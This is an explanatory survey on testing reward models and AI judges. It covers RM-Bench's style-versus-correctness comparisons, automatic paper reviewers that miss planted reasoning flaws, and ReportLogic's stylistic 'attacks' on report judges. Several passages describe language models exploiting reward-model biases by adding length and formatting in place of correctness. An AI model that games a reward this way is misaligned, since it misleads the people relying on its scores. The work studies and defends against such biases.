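Reward models can pick up such habits from accurate data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, note that the longer answer is the preferred one in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets. Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, with *e*ʳ as the strength of an answer. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and a model can use no other information, it fits the data best by scoring the longer answer higher by

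ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Reward models turn the mild imbalance in the data into a strong link between length and score, which models trained on those scores readily exploit.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

A style-only classifier can reveal stylistic clues that got into a test by accident. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, instead varied style on purpose, separately from correctness. Earlier tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most prompts. The method depended on the subject:

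- **Chat (183 prompts):** GPT-4o answered a factual question and then inserted an error, guided by 23 examples. People checked both versions.
- **Mathematics (529) and code (228):** GPT-4o tried each problem several times. Liu and colleagues kept one right and one wrong attempt, using known answers and software tests to tell them apart.
- **Safety (441):** For harmless requests that sound alarming, the wrong answer is a refusal. For harmful requests, the wrong answer complies, and an uncensored version of Llama wrote it.

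(The paper also gives the number of chat prompts as 129, but its published percentages fit 183.)

In one chat example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer wrong answer that added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Pairwise accuracy counts the first comparison as a full win. But a model training on these scores would gain only 0.01 by correcting the error and 0.19 by adding the remark. (The label is also open to challenge, since the cat in the thought experiment is entangled with a radioactive atom.)

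GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. It rewrote each one as plain text and then summarised that version. Every prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues group these by which answer has the more elaborate style:

- **Easy accuracy** covers the three comparisons in which the right answer is more elaborate.
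- **Normal accuracy** covers the three in which the styles match.
- **Hard accuracy** covers the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

Here are invented scores for one prompt. This reward model adds 0.5 points for being right, 0.4 for detail and another 0.8 for formatting.

| | Wrong, concise (4.5) | Wrong, detailed (4.9) | Wrong, formatted (5.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise (5.0)** | Normal: win | Hard: win | Hard: loss |
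| **Right, detailed (5.4)** | Easy: win | Normal: win | Hard: loss |
| **Right, formatted (6.2)** | Easy: win | Easy: win | Normal: win |

The reward model gets 100% on easy and normal comparisons but 33% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%, so its average of 78% is misleading. A language model that had written the concise wrong answer would raise its reward by 0.5 if it corrected the answer, but by 1.2 if it kept the mistake and added detail and formatting.

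Many of the pairs in RM-Bench are less closely matched than the bike lane pairs. The right and wrong solutions in mathematics and code are separate attempts, so they can differ in much more than the error. The advantage is that GPT-4o really made these errors, whereas most tests of prompted judges use planted ones. In chat, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones on average, so a preference for length lowers even normal accuracy there. In mathematics, the lengths are nearly equal.

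### What the first test found

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones.

Even the 46.6% average overstates how well the model spots subtle errors. Its hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. The safety comparisons are a weak test of this ability because refusing a request and complying with it are very different responses. Without them, hard accuracy averages 31%.

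Style did not affect every model, or every subject, in the same way:

| Reward model and subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, chat | 92.3% | 73.4% | 23.7% |
| InternLM2-20B, mathematics | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| SOLAR-10.7B, chat | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

InternLM2-20B strongly favoured elaborate answers in chat but not in mathematics, so a test on mathematical solutions alone would have missed this bias. SOLAR-10.7B slightly favoured plainer answers and did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate. High accuracy on such pairs, called hard accuracy, can therefore come partly from a preference for plain answers, which is also a bias.

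One of the most extreme models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. It scored 87.0% on easy comparisons, 54.2% on normal ones and 15.5% on hard ones. A scorer based only on style would get 100%, 50% and 0%.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether these biases carry over to language models trained on a reward model's scores, using four reward models trained on different datasets. The language models depended less on style for their ratings when their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat. This is consistent with the bias carrying over, though four reward models is a small sample. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench results and the trained model's performance was 0.55 (*p* = 0.07). Liu and colleagues call this a strong correlation, which is too generous. They also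 used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which could have affected the figure.

### Separating better judgement from less bias

A reward model can improve its hard accuracy by getting better at recognising right answers or by caring less about style. A simple version of signal detection theory helps to separate the two. Suppose that being right moves the difference between two scores by *q* and a more elaborate style moves it by *s*, both measured in standard deviations of random variation. Then

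easy = Φ(*q* + *s*), normal = Φ(*q*), hard = Φ(*q* − *s*).

Applying *Z*, the inverse of Φ, to the easy and hard accuracies gives

*q* = ½ [*Z*(easy) + *Z*(hard)] and *s* = ½ [*Z*(easy) − *Z*(hard)].

A good reward model has a high *q* and an *s* near zero. The estimates below are rough because the published accuracies combine four subjects and style differences of varying sizes.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness effect *q* | Style effect *s* |
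|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
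| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary design (2026) | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge design (2026) | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 0.31 | 1.11 |

The Gemma rows come from Wang, Donoway and Murfet. They estimated how each training pair affected easy, normal and hard accuracy, then reweighted the pairs to lower easy accuracy and raise hard accuracy. Lower easy accuracy can reflect less bias, since a biased model gets some easy comparisons right only because the right answer is more elaborate. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the average barely changed. The reweighting made the model much less sensitive to style without making it better at recognising right answers. They used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it is not an independent test of the result. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

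The Phi-3.5 rows show the opposite problem. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. The average rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the more biased model.

### Better labels and stronger models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models can improve on both correctness and style. The team kept the usual training method and worked on the data, collecting 40 million preference pairs and training on 26 million of them. People verified some of the labels, and language models used those as examples when labelling others. The version built on Llama averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench. Most of its gain on hard comparisons seems to come from recognising right answers, since combining its correctness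 effect with the 2024 model's style effect would already give a hard accuracy of about 80%. An experimental version, which also trained on some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 96.0% overall and reached 93.5% on hard comparisons.

A smaller experiment compared ways of getting human labels. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Labels made with notes on what mattered in each task raised it to 72.1, and a full protocol, in which people could also use search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Evidently, human labels are better training data when people check the answers than when they give a quick preference.

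However, the data can't fully explain the 92.8%, because the version built on Qwen3-8B used the same 26 million pairs and averaged only 82.6%. RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from public test sets, and the preference pairs come from more than 40 public sources. Any overlap between the prompts and the pairs could raise the scores without improving the model's judgement of new answers.

Prompted judges have improved too. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 73.1% for GPT-4o and 89.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, both without any special method. Giving the Qwen judge instructions, checklists and tools that it could open when needed raised its average to 91.5%, while putting these resources directly into the prompt lowered the average to 86.3%. Most of the progress since GPT-4o came from the newer model, with a smaller gain from the method. The comparison doesn't give hard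 accuracy, but an average of 91.5% means it is at least 74.5%, even if the judge got every easy and normal comparison right.

Two other methods from 2026 are meant to make a judge reach its verdict for the right reasons. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial before choosing between them. Errors of fact or reasoning are material, and length and formatting usually aren't. The judge received no reward for a wrong verdict, and its reward for a right one depended on how well its reasons matched reference evidence. It averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench.

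*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the second method, which rewards a judge for its verdict on each criterion as well as its final choice. The judge averaged 75.7%. Both papers compare their judges favourably with other systems, but their tables leave out Skywork-V2, which scored 82.6% with the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

The second paper's more important result is that a reward model can choose the better answer more often while giving worse reasons for its choices. Rewarding only the final choice raised the judge's accuracy on final choices from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. This change would count as an improvement on RM-Bench. With the extra supervision, accuracy was 76.7% on final choices and 65.8% on individual criteria.

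Features other than length and Markdown can also bias a score. Liu, Yao and colleagues found one reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" could have similar effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 family, for further biases.

### What is missing for arguments

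RM-Bench covers only part of what makes an argument sound. The errors in its chat responses are false statements, which correspond to false premises, and its mathematical solutions contain reasoning. But a mathematical answer is right or wrong by an agreed standard, and no prompt in the four subjects requires judging whether a trial or a set of injury figures gives enough support to a disputed policy.

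The other common tests have a similar range. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses five standard benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which together cover chat, instruction following, mathematics, code, reasoning, factuality and safety, but not argument on contested questions. A reward model test built from matched arguments on such questions may exist, but it is not among the standard ones.

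This gap matters because developers have no direct way to check most arguments, so they depend on learned scores. Existing tests are strongest in mathematics and code, where developers can often do without a reward model by checking answers directly and rewarding the correct ones.

Contested questions are harder to label. Even for ordinary chatbot answers, annotators agreed only about 63% of the time on a widely used dataset from Anthropic. People may also prefer an argument because they like its conclusion, and a reward model can learn that preference from them. A test for arguments should therefore vary the conclusion as well as the style. The bike lane argument makes this easy, because the evidence that breaks the case for the lanes supports the case against them:

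| Conclusion | Injuries on matched streets "stayed level" | Injuries on matched streets "fell equally" |
|---|---|---|
| The lanes probably cut injuries | Sound | Unsound |
| The lanes probably didn't cut injuries | Unsound | Sound |

Each phrase and each conclusion appears once in a sound argument and once in an unsound one, so a scorer can't raise its overall accuracy by preferring any of them. Writing all four arguments in RM-Bench's three styles would give nine comparisons for each conclusion, from which easy, normal and hard accuracy could be calculated as before.

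The tester could then compare the two conclusions while keeping the evidence and style the same. The sound argument supports the lanes with "stayed level" and opposes them with "fell equally". Suppose that, over many such topics, a reward model picks the sound argument 90% of the time when that argument supports new public spending and 40% when it opposes the spending. The model's scores would depend heavily on the conclusion, and a language model trained on them would learn to argue for public spending even when the evidence was against it.

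## Automatic reviewers given research papers with broken reasoning

An automatic reviewer is a program that reads a research paper and writes a review, usually with a score. Most consist of a language model and a prompt, though some developers also train the model on human reviews. Papers are much longer than the answers that reward models score, and a changed sentence in the abstract may conflict with a table ten pages later. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made small edits that broke the reasoning of published papers, then checked whether the reviews changed. For comparison, they also made edits that did not affect the papers' soundness, which most tests of automatic reviewers do not do.

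### A paper as a chain of support

Dycke and Gurevych treat an empirical paper as a chain with four levels. For example, a study of bike lanes could compare injuries on streets with and without lanes (the method) and observe that injuries fell only on streets with lanes (the result). The researchers might infer that the lanes cut injuries on those streets (the conclusion) and report that protected lanes make the city safer (the finding).

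Write *C*(*f*) for the conclusions behind a finding *f*, and *R*(*c*) for the results behind a conclusion *c*. Then:

- A finding *f* is sound if every conclusion in *C*(*f*) is sound and together they support *f*.
- A conclusion *c* is sound if every result in *R*(*c*) is sound and together they support *c*.
- A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly produce it.

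A paper is unsound if the reasoning for any of its findings is broken, but its score is not all-or-nothing. The papers in the study had between three and four findings on average, and a fair reviewer might take off only a little if a paper exaggerated one of them.

Dycke and Gurevych edited the three levels other than the method, because judging a method often requires specialist knowledge, while a reader can check most of the other links from the paper alone.

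| Level | Original | Altered version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | ChatGPT scores 0.907 for consistency | It scores 0.807 | Conclusions based on the higher score may no longer follow |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a maths test by 5% | The text adds "an even greater improvement of 7%" | No experiment in the paper supports the 7% |
| Finding | A speech model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech methods | It beats all existing models | The experiments compared it with only some of them |

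Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause or swapped cause and effect.

The altered conclusion and finding in the table make their papers look more impressive, while the altered result makes its paper look less impressive. A reviewer that accepted every claim as true might raise its score for the first two papers and lower it for the third.

GPT-4o-mini carried out most of the steps for breaking each paper's reasoning. It mapped the chain of reasoning, picked the most important finding it could undermine, and changed the text, tables and captions to match. This produced 391 versions with broken reasoning from 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences. Another model made 540 neutral versions by switching between active and passive sentences, changing American spelling to British, adding small language mistakes or rearranging the layout. On average,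 the neutral edits changed slightly more text than the edits that broke the reasoning.

Twelve automatic reviewers then read the papers. Nine were general language models with either a generic prompt or the conference's guidelines. TreeReviewer splits the job among several agents, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer are smaller models trained on peer reviews.

### Measuring the reaction

Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of each altered version and the original paper by the number of soundness-related topics they discussed, the share of their remarks that were positive, and their overall scores. If the reasoning is broken, a good reviewer should say more about soundness, make proportionally fewer positive remarks, and give a lower score.

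The comparisons for one paper are not independent, because they all use the same original review. If that review happened to be unusually harsh, the reviews of every altered version would look generous beside it. A linear mixed-effects model allows for this. In its simplest form, the change in the review of version *j* of paper *i* is

*d*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *bB*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *B* is 1 for a version with broken reasoning and 0 for a neutral one. The term *u*ᵢ covers whatever all versions of paper *i* share, including a harsh original review, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. The average change after a neutral edit is *a*, and *b* is the extra change when the edit breaks the reasoning. The null hypothesis is that *b* is zero.

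To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych also calculated an effect size,

*z* = |*A*_broken − *A*_neutral| / *σ*_neutral,

where each *A* is an average change and *σ* is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits. Suppose a reviewer's score falls by 0.3 points on average after broken reasoning and by 0.1 after neutral edits, and its changes after neutral edits have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then *z* is 0.2. They averaged *z* over the three outcomes. Unlike the *z* for wins and losses, this one does not grow with the number of pairs.

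### No significant reaction

After correction for multiple testing, none of the 12 reviewers reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to neutral edits on any of the three outcomes. Before correction, two of the 36 tests fell below *p* = 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

Dycke and Gurevych also built a simulated reviewer to check that their measures could detect a reaction. It paraphrased an existing review for every version of a paper, and for the broken versions it added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its reaction was significant on all three outcomes. The table compares it with some of the real reviewers, and shows how much each reviewer's review of a neutral version repeated the points in its review of the original.

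| Reviewer | *z* | Points shared by the two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reviewer, told of the flaw | 1.702 | 96% |
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 | 32% |
| Phi-4, generic prompt | 0.072 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic prompt | 0.063 | 57% |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.018 | 49% |

Even the small values of *z* exaggerate the reactions. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, a reviewer that doesn't react at all will still get a value above zero by chance. If the versions were independent and equally variable, the standard error of the difference would be about

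√(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.066

standard deviations, and the average size of a chance difference would be about 0.053. The 12 real reviewers averaged 0.057.

The order of the real reviewers therefore means very little. Reviewer2 ranked first, but its *p*-values ranged from 0.145 to 0.641. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that conference guidelines may distract the models, because generic prompts tended to get higher *z* values. But the differences are small and DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, so there may be no real effect to explain.

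### How much the result rules out

The edits may not have broken the reasoning. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 92 edits and judged that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness, but their chance-corrected agreement on this question was only 0.20. For a yes-or-no question, that means two researchers gave the same answer about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They disagreed most about edits to conclusions and findings, such as inserting the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just mean "large".

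The annotators also saw the edits highlighted, as did the students who checked the FBI errors. They judged whether an edit did damage, not whether the damage was enough to change a fair review. For example, if ChatGPT's consistency falls from 0.907 to 0.807, the results still support the claim that its answers are fairly consistent. They would fail to support only a stronger claim, such as that ChatGPT beats a rival that scores 0.85.

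Dycke and Gurevych reply that they looked at average effects because no review can mention every problem, and that the comparison with neutral edits over hundreds of versions allows for some faulty ones. This is a good answer to random noise, but it doesn't help if most of the edits are too mild, which would shrink the average effect for any reviewer, even a careful one. The test pools all three kinds of edit, so a reviewer that rewarded inflated claims and penalised weakened results could show no overall effect, although it would be reacting to how impressive the paper looked rather than to its logic.

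The reviews also varied a lot when the reasoning was intact. GPT-4o-mini was among the most consistent reviewers, yet only 57% of the points in its two reviews appeared in both. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the variation to sensitivity to surface features of the text. For Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, some of it may be ordinary randomness, because both ran with settings that give different output each time. Running them twice on the same unedited paper would have separated the two causes.

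Whatever its source, this variation makes a reaction harder to detect and makes the simulated reviewer an unfair standard. That reviewer kept paraphrasing one review, so its spread under neutral edits was artificially small. If a real reviewer made the same changes as the simulated one for every flaw, but its reviews varied three times as much, its *z* would be about 0.57. If it caught only a fifth of the flaws, its *z* would average about 0.11, within the study's margin of error of roughly 0.13. So the experiment is strong evidence that these reviewers did not react to most of the flaws, but it can't show that they missed all of them.

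Some reviewers may not have been given the evidence they needed. A reviewer can't detect that the text contradicts a table if the table is missing from its input, however well it reasons. Dycke and Gurevych removed the appendices and truncated papers that were too long for a model to read reliably. They suspect that the truncation hurt Phi-4's performance when the guidelines took up part of its limited context window.

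They also argue that a reviewer unaffected by flaws under these controlled conditions will fail on real papers too. That claim is too strong, because some real papers have much worse flaws than an added 7%. Review scores seem to react to other kinds of damage. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment by Tyser and colleagues in which scores were sensitive to overclaiming, theoretical errors, citation problems and too little discussion of limitations. As Dycke and Gurevych point out, that experiment used broad changes, such as leaving out related work, which affect more than the logic. The scores may have fallen because the papers were less complete.

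### Flaws that a reviewer noticed but left out

A review can stay much the same even if the reviewer has noticed the flaw. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested directly whether reviewers noticed it, using 115 of the same papers, each with three broken versions. A language model judged whether any weakness listed in the review identified the planted flaw.

| Reviewer | Altered findings | Altered results | Altered conclusions | All |
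|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview (Qwen3.5-397B) | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview (Qwen3.5-397B) | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ProReviewer (Qwen3-8B) | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |

ProReviewer did best with a far smaller model. It reads a paper section by section, keeps a log of claims to check, open questions and notes, and uses the log to decide what to read next. Fang and colleagues trained it partly by rewarding reviews that addressed technical details and referred to specific parts of the paper.

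Fang and colleagues also used the log to examine 50 missed flaws of each kind. In about half of the missed results, ProReviewer had not compared the altered number with the relevant table or figure. In 44% of the missed conclusions, it had logged the inconsistency but filled the review with other criticisms, such as missing baselines. Adding these to the 27% it reported suggests that it detected about 59% of the altered conclusions and reported fewer than half of those. Developers could get many of the unreported flaws into the review by changing how the system chooses what to report.

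Reversed causation was the hardest flaw to catch. If an edit changes "A causes B" to "B causes A", each sentence is plausible on its own, so the reviewer has to work out from the experiment which one the evidence supports.

The detection rates are probably a little too high. In a check against human judgements, 12% of the model's reported detections were wrong, for example because it counted a general request to discuss generalisability as spotting a specific overclaim. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure how often reviews of the unaltered papers contained comments that would have counted as detections.

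### Would human reviewers have reacted?

Dycke and Gurevych did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so their study can't show whether people would have done better. There is reason to doubt that they would have, since *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) cites several controlled experiments in which flawed papers frequently got past human reviewers.

A related study looked at how people reach a verdict, though without altering any papers. For *STRICTA*, Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024) asked more than 40 biomedical researchers and students to assess 22 papers in 45 steps, such as describing a figure or deciding whether the results were plausible. They trained a statistical model on the yes-or-no answers and used it to simulate what would happen to the final verdict if one answer changed. Write *Y* = 1 for a positive verdict and *x* for the answer to one question. The average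 causal effect of that answer is

ACE = E[*Y* | do(*x* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*x* = 0)],

where "do" means setting the answer in the simulation instead of observing it. Judging that the conclusions fully answered the research questions made a positive verdict 37 percentage points more likely. Judging that the paper was clear and concise added 20 points.

Dycke and colleagues conclude that people favour well-written papers regardless of the science. But each participant answered all the questions about a paper, so someone who disliked it overall may have marked down both the writing and the conclusions. A simulation can separate the two only if its causal model is right, and this model came from interviews with two experts.

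Even if the effects are accurate, they describe what happens after a reader has judged the conclusions inadequate. They don't show how often a reader would make that judgement if someone inserted an unsupported conclusion into the paper.

### Asking for errors or asking for a review

An automatic reviewer may miss a flaw partly because nobody has told it to look for one. In a pilot test, Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 gave much more useful answers to specific questions than to a request to write a review. For their main test, they wrote 13 short computer science papers, planted an error in each and told GPT-4 to check the claims.

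GPT-4 found seven of the 13 errors. Liu and Shah gave it nine attempts at each paper, using three prompts three times each, and counted a success if any attempt found the error. With the least successful prompt, it found five. All six papers where it missed the error stated a false claim without the full proof, so GPT-4 had no faulty step to find and had to know or work out that the claim was wrong. Liu and Shah consider its success rate comparable to that of human reviewers, but a human reviewer doesn't normally get nine attempts.

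GPT-4 did worse when it had to make an overall judgement. Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better, and GPT-4 chose the wrong one in six. In one pair it was swayed by bombastic language, and in another it preferred a positive result for no good reason. It chose correctly when one abstract misinterpreted a null result. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast with the first test suggests that a model may be able to find errors when told to and still fail to use that ability when it compares papers.

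Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and gave the papers to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. With an ordinary prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%. Including the papers' figures lowered detection but raised the scores the models gave.

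### Newer models

The models that Dycke and Gurevych tested date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent ones catch many more planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each model received either one sentence asking for a referee report or nearly a thousand lines of instructions.

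| Model | Short prompt, astrophysics | Short prompt, machine learning | Detailed prompt, astrophysics | Detailed prompt, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 63.9% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so one model's result is weak evidence of how another will do. Two small models trained specially for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors. Specialised training did not guarantee a reaction to broken reasoning in the 2025 study either.

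The general problems are the most similar to Dycke and Gurevych's edits, since they include references to nonexistent evidence and methods that don't match the results. GPT-5.5 caught about two-thirds of them with the short prompt, far above the 15% to 27% in *ProReviewer*. But the general problems also include typing errors and direct contradictions between the abstract and the main text, and at least the contradictions should be easier to catch than an exaggerated finding.

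Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, a panel of language models judged fewer than 10% of the objections to these copies clearly false. This percentage counts objections, so it doesn't show how many sound papers a reviewer wrongly flagged. The panel rejected a much larger share of the objections to the mathematics, 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

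These figures suggest another reason why a planted flaw might barely affect a review. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 unaltered machine learning papers, or about nine per paper, and the panel judged only 12 of the objections clearly false. A reviewer that catches a planted flaw adds one more objection to a long list, so its score may hardly change. Zubeldia and colleagues measured detection rather than scores, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.5 would give the broken papers lower marks. Having it score the 391 broken and 540 neutral versions would test this.

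Long lists of comments also make detection rates harder to interpret. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, the best result for a single system, but it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught 30 with 125 comments. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct, so a system could improve its result just by making more comments.

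*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a similar method on 74 papers from eight fields, and Litvak reports that its best system found 71.6% of the planted errors. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, two not to be errors and five ambiguous, so a perfect reviewer would probably score below 100%.

The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. The 71% therefore partly reflects how difficult Litvak made the test, and it is less informative than the pattern of failures. Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out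 that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but none of the systems pointed out the omission.

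## Judges of long research reports with missing support

Litvak removed support from papers on purpose, but support is often missing from the long reports that AI systems write from web searches. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model judges notice when it is missing. One report in the study covered the market for cell lysis devices, which break cells open so that labs can study the contents. It stated that growth in the biomedical industry had raised demand for the devices, but left out which kinds of lab work were growing and why labs would need more machines. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't check the reasoning behind it.

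### Three layers and eight dimensions

Zhao and colleagues assess whether a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's reasoning, not whether its facts are correct. They divide this into three layers:

- **Macro-Logic** covers the whole report. It should make a clear claim that answers the question, its sections should work together, and it shouldn't contradict itself.
- **Expositional-Logic** covers the explanation. The report should introduce concepts before relying on them, and neighbouring passages should connect logically, which is called local coherence.
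- **Structural-Logic** covers the support for the report's claims.

The last layer has three dimensions, based on Toulmin's account of argument. Here is what each might require of the market report:

| Dimension | What it requires | In the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Specific, relevant support for the main claims | Figures on sales or the amount of lab work |
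| Warrants and causal reasoning | An explanation of why the evidence supports the conclusion | The reason that more lab work leads to more purchases |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Limits, exceptions and other possibilities | A warning that labs might share machines instead |

The second dimension is stricter than soundness, because an argument can be sound even if its warrant is unstated. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had a language model write out the premises of 3,175 arguments, and on average about 41% of the premises were implicit, so a judge that penalised every missing premise would mark down nearly every argument.

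### How people compared the reports

Four language models wrote reports on questions from a research benchmark and from the websites Zhihu and Quora, with instructions to write at least 3,000 words in English or 6,000 characters in Chinese. Twenty-five annotators, all with at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics or philosophy, compared 1,572 pairs of reports on the eight dimensions and overall. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label.

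For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both reports and wrote a rubric with a specific question for each dimension, a good and a bad example, and hints about where to look. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the rubrics helped on 200 pairs. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Guidance | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
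| None | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General definitions | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Rubric for each pair | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

Kappa compares the observed agreement *P* with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

The general definitions raised kappa by 0.30 but raw agreement by less than nine percentage points. Much of the rise in kappa came from lower chance agreement, because annotators spread their verdicts more evenly over "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". The specific rubrics added little more. Some of that gain could have come from Claude directing all three annotators to the same passages, whether or not those passages mattered most.

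### Planted flaws and changes of style

Zhao and colleagues built a test closer to matched pairs by sampling 300 instances and having Gemini 2.5 Pro alter a report from each. Two people checked the changes and rejected any that were too broad, too weak or too obvious.

One kind of change introduces a flaw in a single dimension, for example by removing a warrant. In a published example for the qualifiers dimension, the original report describes a new financial infrastructure as a "potential" development with serious problems still to solve. The altered version calls it "inevitable" and says only minor adjustments are likely. This edit changes both the tone and the reasoning, so a judge could react to either.

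The other kind of change is meant to leave the logic intact. It takes five forms:

- repeating points in different words to add length
- adding headings, numbering and signposts
- adding general words of caution
- labelling existing statements as "evidence"
- spelling out causal links with words like "because" and "therefore"

The judges compared each altered report with the original, using a rubric written for that pair. Zhao and colleagues call the share of changes that fool a judge the attack success rate, and they count ties differently for the two kinds of change:

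- A planted flaw succeeds if the judge prefers the damaged report on the targeted dimension or declares a tie.
- A change of style succeeds only if the judge prefers the altered report.

Suppose a judge prefers the original report in 60 of 100 comparisons, declares 30 ties and prefers the altered report in 10. The success rate is 40% if the alterations are planted flaws, where ties count as successes, and 10% if they are changes of style, where ties don't count. A judge that always declared a tie would produce rates of 100% and 0%. The two rates are therefore not comparable, and a high rate for planted flaws doesn't mean that the judge preferred bad reasoning.

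The paper plots the rates on a chart without printing the numbers, but describes the pattern:

| Judge | Success of planted flaws |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | High on nearly every dimension |
| o3 | High on warrants and local coherence |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max | Much lower than for DeepSeek-V3 |
| LogicJudge, trained for this task | Low on most dimensions, higher on local coherence |

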